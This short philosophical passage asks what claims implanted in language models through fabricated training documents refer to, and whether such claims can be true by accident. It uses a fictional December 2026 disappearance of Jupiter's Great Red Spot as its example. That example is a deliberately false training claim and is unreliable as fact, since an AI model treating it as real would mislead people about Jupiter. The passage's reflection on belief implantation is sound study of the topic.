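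A claim is about the same things whether a model believes it or only pretends to. A novel in which Napoleon wins at Waterloo is still about Napoleon. So an implanted claim that contains real names is best understood as misrepresenting the things they name, even if the model treats it as a story. If the names are invented, the structure it produces in the model does not refer to anything in the world.

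An implanted claim could also turn out to be true. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's training documents, a spacecraft finds in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has vanished. If the spot did vanish that month, a model trained on the document would be right about Jupiter, because the name traces causally back to the planet. But the model's state would carry no information about the disappearance, because the disappearance would not have helped cause the document.
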